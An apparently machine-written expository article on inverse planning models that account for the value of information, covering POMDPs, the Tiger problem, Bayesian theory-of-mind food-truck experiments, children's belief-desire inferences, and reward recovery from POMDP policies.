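# Inverse planning models that include the value of information

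## Why an agent's search can be mistaken for its goal

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals or beliefs from its actions. An observer assumes that the agent plans more or less sensibly, and asks which goals or beliefs would have led it to act as it did. Psychologists use the method to model how people infer one another's goals and beliefs. Computer scientists use a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), to recover an agent's preferences from its behaviour, for instance so that a machine can imitate a human expert. Most early models assumed that the agent can see everything that matters to it. Often it cannot, and some of its actions then serve to gather information.

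Suppose someone gets up from a desk, walks to the window, looks out and walks back. A reasonable guess is that they were about to go out and wanted to know whether it was raining. Being at the window had no value to them in itself, but what they saw from there might change what they did next. An observer who assumes that people walk only towards things they want will conclude that this person wanted to be at the window, and will then have trouble explaining why they left so soon. To model the walk correctly, the observer needs a planner that assigns value to seeing.

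### Goals from actions

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, gave the method a precise form. The observer starts with a prior, which is a probability for each goal before any action, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

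The likelihood comes from a model of planning. For each candidate goal the observer computes the expected value Q of every available action, and then assumes softmax choice:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q(action))

Better actions are exponentially more probable, and the parameter β sets how strongly the agent favors them. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action.

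In an invented example, a person stands in the middle of a corridor with a door at one end and a window at the other, and each step has a cost of 1. The person takes three steps towards the window, stops just short of it, looks out, and takes three steps back. If the goal is the door, a step towards the window leaves two more steps to walk than a step towards the door would. With β = 1, each step towards the window is therefore e², or about 7.4, times more probable if the goal is the window than if it is the door. After three steps, an observer puts the odds at about 400 to 1 for the window. The three steps back cancel this exactly, so the observer ends at even odds between the two goals, either of which would make half the walk a mistake.

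Baker and colleagues recognised that real behaviour would often look like this. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns, and runs the other way. They built three models to handle such cases. The first gives the agent one fixed goal, so it treats any detour as noise. The second lets the goal change along the way, and the third lets the agent have a subgoal, such as posting a letter, before its final one. They tested the models by showing people animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes. They assumed that the aliens could see the whole maze, so the aliens had nothing to find out. When people judged where an alien had been heading at an earlier point in its path, their judgements correlated at 0.95 with the changing-goal model's predictions. When people predicted a new path from old ones, the correlation with the subgoal model's predictions was 0.96.

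The subgoal model comes closest to describing the person at the window, but its predictions fail when circumstances change. An observer who has learned that this person likes to stop at the window will predict the same visit even when the blinds are down or the radio has just given the weather.

IRL has the same difficulty in a more general form, because it looks for a whole reward function (a number for each action in each state of the world), while the maze models look only for a destination. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) starts from Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the problem, which is to find the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Infinitely many reward functions fit any one policy (a rule for choosing actions). A reward of zero everywhere always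 fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Most of the algorithms that followed Russell's statement ignored the sensory inputs, because they assumed the agent had access to the true state of the world.

### Why a fully observed model has no place for looking

That assumption comes from the kind of decision problem that the observer attributes to the agent. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). In the account that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give of it, the agent may be quite unsure what its actions will do but is never unsure what state it is in. The value of a state, under the best policy, satisfies the Bellman equation:

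V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ of T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An action matters in this equation only through its immediate reward and the state it leads to. The trip to the window takes effort and ends in the state where it began, so a planner of this kind will make the trip only if being at the window is itself rewarding.

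People make such round trips even when they are short of time. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) recorded people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. In a small share of cases, a player about to drop a piece first moved it to the nearest side wall and back. This took time and left the board unchanged. Their explanation is that the player was counting squares from the wall to check the column. They called this an epistemic action, one that an agent takes for what it reveals, and contrasted it with pragmatic action, which an agent takes to bring the world closer to its goal.

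Their evidence for this reading is the height of the drop. Players ordinarily dropped a piece from an average height of 13 to 16 squares, depending on their skill, but the average was 19 to 20 when they had first moved the piece to the wall. A long drop leaves more room for error and more time to check, so players checked most often when checking was most useful. Neither noise nor a preference for moving pieces to the wall would produce that pattern.

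Kirsh and Maglio concluded that a planner's states must describe what the agent knows as well as the physical situation. Their idea of epistemic action included not only looking and listening but also moves that spare the player mental work, such as turning a piece on the screen because that is quicker than imagining it turned. They argued that valuing such moves requires knowing how the player's attention and memory work, which the standard theory of the value of information leaves out. An ideal planner does not need such moves, because thinking takes it no time or effort. In the models that follow, an epistemic action is therefore one that uncovers a fact about the world.

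### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) supplies the missing part. It keeps the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, and adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has brought it to state s′. The agent no longer sees the state. It carries a belief state b, a probability distribution over the possible states, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

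b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ over s of T(s, a, s′) b(s), divided by P(o | b, a)

The agent works out where its action has probably taken it, gives more weight to the states in which its observation was more likely, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If a move would take it past the end of the row, it stays where it is. The robot tries to move east and does not see the goal, so its beliefs in squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries to move east again, still does not see the goal, and raises its belief in square 4 to 0.736. The robot was trying to reach the goal with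 both moves, and it also learned that it had probably started on the far side of the goal.

A properly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's past that bears on its future, so the agent can plan over beliefs as an MDP agent plans over states:

V(b) = max over a of [ Σ over s of b(s) R(s, a) + γ × Σ over o of P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The walk to the window now changes the person's belief. When they return to the desk, they may expect to do better given that new belief.

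The equation does not label actions as epistemic or goal-directed. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a merit, because in general every action has both kinds of effect. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and one that drives into a dead end learns that it is a dead end. In *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, Loader (2012) uses the same overlap to object to Kirsh and Maglio, and doubts whether the two terms name types of action in the same sense. The objection is fair against any attempt to sort movements into two types. It has less force against asking how much of an action's value to the agent comes from what the agent will observe, a question that has a numerical answer in a POMDP.

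### What a look is worth

The definition goes back to the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who in 1966 asked what a person facing a single choice should pay a clairvoyant to remove all uncertainty first. The answer is the difference between what they can expect if they choose after hearing the truth and what they can expect if they choose now. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the commoner case of an imperfect report. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes the two expectations side by side:

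with the observation: Σ over o of P(o) × max over a of Σ over s of b(s | o) R(s, a)

without it: max over a of Σ over s of b(s) R(s, a)

The maximum is now inside the sum because the agent can choose a different action for each possible observation. The value of information comes entirely from that choice. If the agent would take the same action whatever it observed, the observation has no value, even if the agent learns a lot from it.

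For a sequence of decisions, a closed-loop planner solves the equation over beliefs as it stands, so it accounts for what it will observe and how it will respond. An open-loop planner predicts how its actions will affect the world but ignores future observations, so it must choose one course of action in advance. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, define the value of information at a belief as the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value, as Wei does.

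For an ideal planner this difference is never negative, because a closed-loop planner can always ignore what it observes and do exactly as well as the open-loop planner. The same result follows from the shape of the value function. The expected value of any fixed plan is linear in the agent's belief, and the best achievable value is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex. An observation can lead to several different beliefs, whose probability-weighted average is the belief the agent would have had without observing. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the best achievable values under those beliefs is at least the best achievable value without the observation. This guarantee does not apply to an agent that misjudges how reliable its senses are, and an observation may still be worth less than the time or effort it takes.

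Wei points out that the bare comparison is somewhat artificial, since real agents observe things whether or not they planned to. So Wei also considers an agent that takes in every observation but always plans as if no more will come. Such an agent will put on a coat if it happens to see rain, but it will never walk to the window to check for rain.

### The Tiger problem

The standard small example is the Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a treasure behind it and the other with a tiger. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the version used here, the agent may also walk away for a reward of 0, opening a door ends the game, and rewards are not discounted.

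At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one at once is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. It now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, so opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is much better than −45 but still worse than walking away. Opening a door is better than walking away only if the agent is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that the tiger is behind the other one.

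| What the agent has heard | Probability of the likelier side | Value of opening the other door | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 | Walk away |
| One sound | 0.85 | −6.5 | Walk away |
| Two sounds, same side | 0.97 | +6.68 | Open |
| Two sounds, opposite sides | 0.50 | −45 | Walk away |

If an agent that cares only about treasure and tigers can listen only once, then, it will walk away whatever it hears, so listening lowers its reward by 1 and brings no benefit. Listening still reduces its uncertainty, from 1 bit to about 0.61 by Shannon's measure. An agent with an information bonus, a reward for reducing uncertainty whether or not this helps with anything else, would count that as a gain. Active inference, the framework that Wei examines, builds a term of this kind into the agent's objective.

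With two listens the result changes. Both sounds are correct with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. If the sounds agree, the agent opens a door. If they disagree, they cancel out and it leaves. The plan's expected value is 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = 4.975, or 2.975 after subtracting 1 for each listen. Howard's clairvoyant would be worth 10.

So the first listen is worth making only because the agent may then listen again and open a door. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds no value in information here, while one that looks three steps ahead finds a value of 2.975. The first listen's appeal comes from what the agent will hear, since listening and then doing the best it can is worth −1 if the agent ignores all sounds and 2.975 if it uses them.

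An agent earns more if it can listen more times. With no limit on listening, it does best to wait until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, for an average net reward of about 5.16. The original game differs in that it has no exit and starts a new round after each door is opened, so listening delays the next treasure. Kaelbling and colleagues found that, with discounting, the best rule in that game is to wait for a lead of two, or five if hearing is right only 65% of the time.

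An observer who assumes the agent plans fewer steps ahead than it does will see the first listen as a pure loss of 1 and wrongly conclude that the agent is careless or enjoys listening. Even an observer with the right model may learn little from a single listen, because in the original game, when two or three steps remain, listening is the best first action whatever the agent believes about the tiger.

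### Telling the two apart, and the price of doing so

Tiger is an easy case for an observer who already knows the rewards, but inverse planning has to infer them, as Choi and Kim do when they recover reward functions for Tiger from the agent's policy. An agent that listens at a door may want to know where the tiger is, or it may like the sound, and an observer who sees it listen only once cannot tell which. The two motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. An agent that wants to know will stop listening once it is sure enough, and will not listen at all when nothing it could hear would change its choice, whereas one that likes the sound would still have reason to listen in both cases. The Tetris players revealed their motive in a similar way, by checking more before long drops. The first question about these models is how far an observer can rely on such differences,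 and whether there are cases in which no amount of behaviour would reveal them.

The other is how much computation they need. Baker and colleagues identified POMDPs as the natural next step for inverse planning but did not take it, in part because optimal planning in them is intractable. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible histories. Laouar and colleagues note that with A actions and O observations, a closed-loop planner that looks d steps ahead faces (A × O)^d histories, against A^d for an open-loop planner. Four actions and two observations, as in Tiger with an exit, give 512 histories at three steps if no action ends the game, and more than a billion at ten. The open-loop planner has about a million at ten steps, but it never acts to gather information. This is the forward problem of choosing well given what the agent wants and believes. An observer has to solve it again for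 every hypothesis about those wants and beliefs.

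## The food-truck experiments: inferring desire for something that is not there

Two years after the maze experiments, the same group gave its observer a POMDP planner. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) presented what they believed was the first attempt to explain how people judge an agent's beliefs and desires together by inverting a POMDP. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested the model against more alternative models and added a second experiment. The model is called Bayesian theory of mind (BToM). "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to explain what others do by what they think and want.

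Both papers use the same scene. A student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, and some days one spot is empty. From his door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, pauses, and goes back to the Korean truck.

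People who watch this walk judge that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least. They also judge that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The changing-goal model from the maze experiments could describe the same walk as a change of goal from the far spot to the near one. But it would not explain why the goal changed, and it could not identify the Mexican truck as what he wanted, since that truck is nowhere on the map.

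### From line of sight to a joint inference

BToM models the student one step at a time. It first computes what he can see from where he stands, which is everything in any direction that no wall blocks. What he sees rules out some arrangements of the trucks. At his door he sees the Korean truck, so the far spot must hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The 2011 version also includes a small chance that he overlooks something in plain view.

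He then revises his belief. The trucks stay where they are during the walk, so Bayes' rule takes a simpler form than in a general POMDP:

b_new(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) × b_old(y)

Here y is an arrangement of the trucks, x is the student's position and o is what he sees. For most of the walk nothing new comes into view, so his belief stays the same. When he rounds the corner, nearly all of the probability moves to the actual arrangement.

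He then plans his actions. Each action subtracts 1 from his total reward, eating at a truck adds a reward that depends on how much he likes its food, and the episode ends once he has eaten. An approximate POMDP planner computes the value of each action for every position and belief, and a softmax turns these values into action probabilities, as in the mazes.

To reason backwards from the walk, the observer also needs a set of candidate beliefs and desires. In 2011 Baker and colleagues allowed seven levels of reward for each truck, from −20 to 100 in steps of 20. That makes 343 combinations, each a separate planning problem. They laid a similar grid over the student's possible initial beliefs. For a single step in which he looks, updates his belief and acts, the observer then computes:

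P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

B₀ and B₁ are the student's beliefs before and after looking, D is his desires, V is what comes into view, S is the situation and A is his action. The last factor on the right-hand side is the prior over beliefs, desires and situations. The factors before it, from right to left, describe seeing, updating and planning. The full model repeats this along the whole walk. It estimates how much the student likes Mexican food by averaging the reward for the Mexican truck across the grid, weighting each candidate by its posterior probability.

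### One walk, many explanations

Belief and desire are inferred together because an action depends on both. Baker and colleagues opened their 2011 paper with the example of Harold, who crosses campus one Sunday to a library that turns out to be locked. He may want a book and wrongly think the library is open, or he may be almost certain it is closed but need the book so badly that even a slim chance justifies the trip.

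A small invented example shows how the two trade off. Suppose the student is standing at the near truck, where lunch is worth 4 to him. The far spot is two steps away, and coming back takes two more. His favourite truck is worth U, and he thinks it is there with probability p. If he checks and finds it, he ends up with U − 2. If he does not find it, he walks back and eats at the near truck, for 4 − 4 = 0. Checking is therefore worth p(U − 2), and it pays when

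p(U − 2) > 4

The favourite must be worth more than 8.67 if p is 0.6, and more than 15.33 if p is 0.3. So a fairly confident student with a moderate preference would take the same walk as a doubtful student with a strong one.

Softmax choice turns these sharp thresholds into degrees of support. In the table, each unknown has two possible values, all four combinations are equally probable at the start, and β is 1.

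| Worth of favourite (U) | Student's belief that it is there (p) | Value of checking | Probability that he checks | Observer's posterior after he sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The walk makes both a strong desire and a confident belief more probable. It also makes the observer's estimate of one depend on the other. If the observer later learned that the favourite was worth only 8, the probability that the student had been confident would rise from 0.68 to 0.80, because a weak desire explains the walk only alongside a confident belief. If the observer instead learned that the favourite was worth 16, that probability would fall to 0.64.

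In the third row, the student goes only because he can turn back. If he had to commit to the far spot in advance, the trip would be worth 0.3 × 16 − 2 = 2.8, less than the 4 he could have at once. Being able to look and then choose raises its value to 4.2. In the fourth row, he would go even if he had to commit in advance, because the trip would be worth 7.6. Looking first adds only 0.8, so he is walking mostly to reach the truck. An observer who sees him set off cannot tell which case applies.

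His choice after looking narrows the possibilities. Until he turns the corner, he might be hoping for the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or either one. Suppose he finds the Lebanese truck. He can eat there or go back for a lunch worth 4 − 2 = 2. If Lebanese food were worth even 8 to him, he would go back only about 1 time in 400, treating the return as a single choice. So if he does go back, the hope of Mexican food must have justified the walk by itself, and the observer's estimates of how much he wanted it and how likely he thought it was both rise. If he had found the far spot empty, the observer could not have learned from his return which of the two trucks he had hoped for.

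The trade-off between U and p for the Mexican truck remains, because the observer learns nothing about the student from the truck's absence. A longer walk would help the observer somewhat. If the far spot were four steps away instead of two, the thresholds would rise to 13.33 at p = 0.6 and 26.67 at p = 0.3. An observer who doubts that anyone values lunch that highly would conclude that a student who walked so far was fairly confident of finding the truck.

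### Experiment 1: beliefs and desires

Baker and colleagues tested the model on short animations of such walks, which shaded whatever the student could not see. They varied the shape of the building, the student's starting point, his path and whether a second truck was present, which gave 78 valid scenarios. After each one, participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Sixteen people from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology participant pool gave usable ratings.

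The main analysis covers 73 of the 78 scenarios. It leaves out five in which the student took a roundabout way to check the far spot when a shorter one was available, because no belief or desire in the model could explain his path. To compare models fairly, the researchers repeatedly fitted each one to some of the scenarios and measured how well it predicted the average ratings in the rest. BToM's predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

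They ran the same test on three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost assigns no penalty to walking. The motion heuristic uses no planner and predicts ratings from how far the student moves towards each possible goal or towards an alternative, using weights fitted to people's answers. The last column of the table is for the second experiment, described below.

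| Model | Desires, Experiment 1 | Beliefs, Experiment 1 | Locations, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief and NoCost fail because of what they leave out. A student who already knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have no reason to go behind the building, so TrueBelief can treat the detour only as noise. Its poor score on beliefs shows that participants did not just assume the student knew what they knew about the scene. NoCost leaves out the effort of walking. If walking took no effort in the example above, checking would be worth pU + 4(1 − p), which is more than 4 for any favourite worth more than 4, however unlikely it is to be there. An observer could then infer almost nothing about the student's beliefs from the walk.

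The 2011 paper removed a different part of the model. In its NoObs version, the student has beliefs but never updates them, so nothing he sees can make him turn around. This version scored 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model. These figures come from a somewhat different selection of trials but apparently from the same participants, since both papers report 78 scenarios and 17 volunteers, six women and eleven men, one of whom was excluded. The similar scores therefore show that the result holds under a different analysis, which is weaker evidence than a replication with new participants.

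BToM also predicts patterns in people's ratings that nobody had written into the model. When the student went straight to the Korean truck, participants concluded little about how he ranked the other two. When he checked the far spot, found it empty and came back, they rated his liking for Lebanese and Mexican food about equally. Some animations ended as the far spot came into view, just after a one-frame pause. Participants took the pause as a faint sign that he had hoped for something else if the Lebanese truck was there, but not if the spot was empty.

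The 0.91 correlation for desires mostly reflects differences between seven types of scenario, defined by the student's path and how many trucks are present. People's desire ratings hardly varied within a type, and once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Belief ratings did vary with the layout within types, and the model explained some of that variation (a partial correlation of 0.28).

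The motion heuristic maps movement onto ratings without representing what the student sees or wants. Yet in the table its correlation with people's belief judgements is 0.77, almost the same as that of BToM, which solves a POMDP. Baker and colleagues reply that the correlation overstates how well the heuristic does. Its predictions cover too narrow a range and mostly fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, and a correlation does not penalise a compressed range. They add that the heuristic has the worst score of all on desires, and that they had to build and fit it afresh for the second experiment, with 48 fitted weights instead of the ten used in the first.

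The number of weights is a weak objection, since testing on scenarios left out of the fitting already guards against overfitting. The reply's stronger point is that one model of planning accounts for both kinds of judgement, while the heuristic accounts for only one. But the belief ratings alone give little reason to think that people reason about the student's plans. The evidence for that comes from the desire ratings and from what happened when the task changed.

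### Experiment 2: working out what the agent saw

In the second experiment, participants knew what the agent wanted and had to infer the state of the world. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood in halls to the north, west and east, but participants could not see which cart was in which hall. They learned that the agent preferred Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and would keep searching until he found the best cart that was open. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, while the Colombian one was always open. The carts could be arranged in six ways, and each arrangement had four combinations of open and closed carts, making 24 possible worlds.

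In one scenario, the agent sees the north cart from the entrance, walks far enough to see the west cart, and then returns to the north cart to eat, without ever looking east. He must have known that the east held nothing better, because if the Afghani or Burmese cart had been there, he would have had reason to check it before settling for something worse. So the Colombian cart is in the east. Since he first walked away from the north cart and later ate there, it must be the Burmese one, and the Afghani cart must be in the west and closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which is also the model's inference.

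Other paths are more ambiguous. If the agent looks north, goes west and eats there, the west cart is probably Afghani, but it could be Burmese if the north cart was Afghani and closed. The model and the participants both assigned some probability to each explanation. On a longer path with several reversals, more combinations of open and closed carts fit the agent's behaviour, and participants became less certain even though they had seen more of it.

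Across 19 scenarios and 176 participants recruited online, BToM's predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.91. The motion heuristic's correlation was only 0.61, and it varied widely with the scenarios the researchers used to fit the heuristic. In these scenarios, the meaning of a movement towards a hall depends on what the agent has already seen and rejected, which the heuristic does not track.

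Neither experiment measures whether observers are right, because the researchers designed the walks and there was no real student whose preferences could be checked against the judgements. The correlations show that people's judgements resemble those of an ideal observer who assumes a nearly rational agent. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that people might assume others are more rational than they really are. They don't claim that people search a grid of beliefs and desires in their heads, and suggest that someone might start by assuming the student didn't know what was behind the building, work out his desires from the whole walk, and only then infer what he had believed.

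### Children who name the wrong fruit

If the inference depends on assuming that a detour needs a reason, observers who do not expect efficiency should miss it. Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, turned the scene into a cartoon and showed it to about a hundred children aged three to six and to 54 adults. A hungry bunny announces that he wants one of three fruits in a tree, without making clear which, and then knocks all three down. One lands in front of him and the others roll out of his sight, one behind a wall and one off the platform. In the crucial version, he passes the nearest fruit, looks behind the wall, sees the fruit there and returns to the one he had passed.

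Most three- and four-year-olds said that his favourite was the fruit he finally took. Older children were somewhat more likely to name the missing fruit, and adults more likely still. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reports that two language-model methods made the same error as the younger children on a similar problem about restaurants.

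The youngest children's answers correlated best, at 0.90, with a model that treats the chosen fruit as the favourite, and at 0.72 with BToM. Adults' answers correlated best with BToM, at 0.94, though a model with desires and costs but no beliefs reached 0.92. The gap is small partly because these figures include two easier versions of the film, in which the bunny goes straight to the near fruit or keeps the one behind the wall. In those versions, viewers can name his favourite without thinking about his beliefs.

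Richardson and colleagues offer several explanations for the change with age. Children may get better at thinking about beliefs, or become less distracted by what the bunny ends up eating. They may also come to expect that others will not waste effort, so that a detour seems to need explaining. On that last account, young children interpret the bunny's actions much as the NoCost model interprets the student's.

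### Looking with no lunch in view

In all these experiments, the agent has a practical reason to look. The student is hungry, the bunny wants a fruit, and the instructions in the second food-truck experiment state that the agent searches to find the best cart. BToM's candidate desires consist of rewards for eating at each truck, with none for seeing what is behind the building.

A student who likes Korean food best but is curious about which truck is parked around the corner would walk past the Korean truck, look, and come back to it, just like a student who hopes for Mexican food. BToM cannot represent this explanation, and participants could not report it, since they rated only how much the student liked the trucks and what he believed about the far spot. Their high ratings for the Mexican truck suggest that they thought he was looking for lunch. But the experiments never compared looking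 out of curiosity with looking for food, so they cannot show how well people would tell the two apart.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. People might say that the student's goal was to reach the Mexican truck, or that his immediate goal was to see which truck was there. The model does not represent the second kind of goal separately, but it can still produce the behaviour. If the building had a window near the student's starting point that let him see the far spot but not reach it, BToM would sometimes predict that he goes to the window first, but only when the view might change his choice, as with listening in the Tiger problem.

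## Recovering rewards from POMDP policies: the priest who knows the way to heaven

Unlike BToM, Choi and Kim's method allows a reward for any action in any state, such as listening or asking for directions. It can therefore represent an agent that enjoys searching. It can also wrongly infer that an agent enjoys searching when the search was only a means to something else, as happened in one of their test problems.

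Choi and Kim first described the method at a conference in 2009, and their 2011 paper adds harder test problems and new algorithms. The observer knows the policy of the agent, whom they call the expert, and the whole POMDP except for the reward function, including the agent's starting belief. It looks for a reward function that makes this policy optimal. They had in mind spoken dialogue systems, whose designers may already have good rules for when the system should ask the caller another question and when it should act, but usually set the rewards, including the penalty for asking, by trial and error.

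### Policies as flow charts

There are infinitely many beliefs, so nobody can write down a POMDP policy as a list with one action for each. Choi and Kim instead use a finite-state controller, which works like a flow chart. Each node specifies an action, and an arrow for each possible observation leads to the next node. In Tiger, the expert's controller has five nodes. The agent starts at a listening node, and a sound on the left takes it to another listening node. From there, a second sound on the left leads to opening the right-hand door, while a sound on the right leads back to the start. Two more nodes handle a first sound on the right in the same way.

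The value of being at node n when the true state is s is

V(n, s) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ and o of T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) V(n′, s′)

where a is the node's action and n′ is the node that follows observation o. For a fixed controller these equations are linear, so each value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. To require that the expert's policy do at least as well as some rival policy is then to impose a linear inequality on the rewards.

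Comparing the expert's policy with every rival is difficult in a POMDP. A fully observed problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that it is enough to check rivals that change the action in a single state. In a POMDP, a rival controller can have any number of nodes, even infinitely many, and the observer would have to compare it with the expert's controller at every belief. The full condition therefore consists of infinitely many inequalities.

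### Choosing which rivals to check

Choi and Kim check only beliefs that the agent can reach by following its policy, and each of their test problems has at most 22 such beliefs. They tried three methods for choosing the rival policies to compare with the agent's.

The simplest approach uses one-step deviations from the expert's controller. At some node, the agent takes a different action or moves to different nodes after its observations, then follows the controller again. With N nodes, A actions and Z observations, there are N × A × N^Z such deviations.

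A dynamic-programming update gives a shorter list. The observer builds every new starting node from one action and one arrow per observation, each leading into the expert's controller. This makes A × N^Z nodes. These nodes are used because, if a controller is not optimal, an update of this kind will improve it for at least one belief. This result is Eric Hansen's extension of Ronald Howard's policy improvement theorem to controllers.

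The shortest list comes from the witness theorem of Kaelbling and colleagues. Roughly, if a set of nodes for some action is missing a useful one, the observer can detect this by redirecting just one arrow of a node already in the set, without trying every combination of arrows. This leaves at most N² × Z rivals for actions that the expert uses. Only actions that the expert never takes still need the full dynamic-programming update.

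With two nodes, two actions and two observations, the lists have 16, 8 and 4 members. The gap widens quickly as the number of observations grows, because Z is an exponent in the first two formulas. Each list gives conditions that an optimal policy must meet, but a policy can meet them without being optimal. The conditions cover only some beliefs, and the expert's controller lacks nodes that would be useful only in situations the expert never reaches.

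Many rewards satisfy the inequalities. Following Ng and Russell, Choi and Kim choose the one that maximises

Σ (value of the expert's policy − value of the rival) − λ × Σ |R(s, a)|

The first sum runs over the beliefs and rivals they check, and favours rewards under which deviating from the expert's policy loses a lot of value. The second favours sparse rewards, which are zero for most actions in most states. The weight λ balances the two, and if it is too large, the recovered reward is zero everywhere. No reward may exceed a fixed maximum size. Since the objective and constraints are linear, linear programming finds the solution.

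### Five test problems

For each problem, Choi and Kim computed an expert policy from a known reward, hid the reward, and tried to recover it. They then took the best policy for the learned reward and measured how much less of the true reward it earned than the expert's policy.

| Problem | States | Nodes in expert's controller | One-step deviations | Dynamic-programming update | Witness theorem | Time with witness theorem (seconds) | Value lost |
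|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 5 | 375 | 75 | 39 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1d Maze | 4 | 3 | 54 | 18 | 12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5×5 Grid World | 25 | 2 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 18 | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 | 6.20 | 0 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 16 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 | 3.77 | 13.42 |

The middle columns show the number of rival policies. On problems where more than one method could run, the methods found the same reward. Heaven/Hell has 11 observations, so only the method based on the witness theorem could handle it.

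In Tiger, the learned reward for listening was 0, although the true one is −1. This error is smaller than it looks, because the game starts again after each door is opened. The agent always has another action to take, so adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by the same amount. An agent that gets 0 for listening, +11 for the treasure and −99 for the tiger behaves exactly like one that gets −1, +10 and −100. The agent's behaviour therefore shows only how the reward for listening compares with the rewards for opening doors, not whether the reward for listening is negative.

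The difference would matter in the undiscounted version of Tiger with an exit. In that game, an agent that can listen for free has no reason to stop until it is practically certain where the tiger is.

Choi and Kim also use Tiger to explain why they do not score a learned reward by its numerical distance from the true one. A reward of −1 for listening, +5.68 for the treasure and −100 for the tiger leads to the expert's policy. A reward of +3.05 for listening, with the correct +10 for the treasure and −100 for the tiger, is slightly closer to the true reward but leads to a different optimal policy, whose value under the true reward is 1.02 instead of 1.93.

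In the two navigation problems, the learned rewards partly reflect the expert's habits. The 1d Maze is the row of four squares with a goal in the third. The true reward at the goal is the same whichever way the agent moves, but the expert always moves left there, and the learned reward is positive only for that move. In the Grid World, the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one and can sense only adjacent walls. The learned reward is positive at the goal, and slightly positive for the expert's moves in three squares near it. Neither difference changes the value of the best policy.

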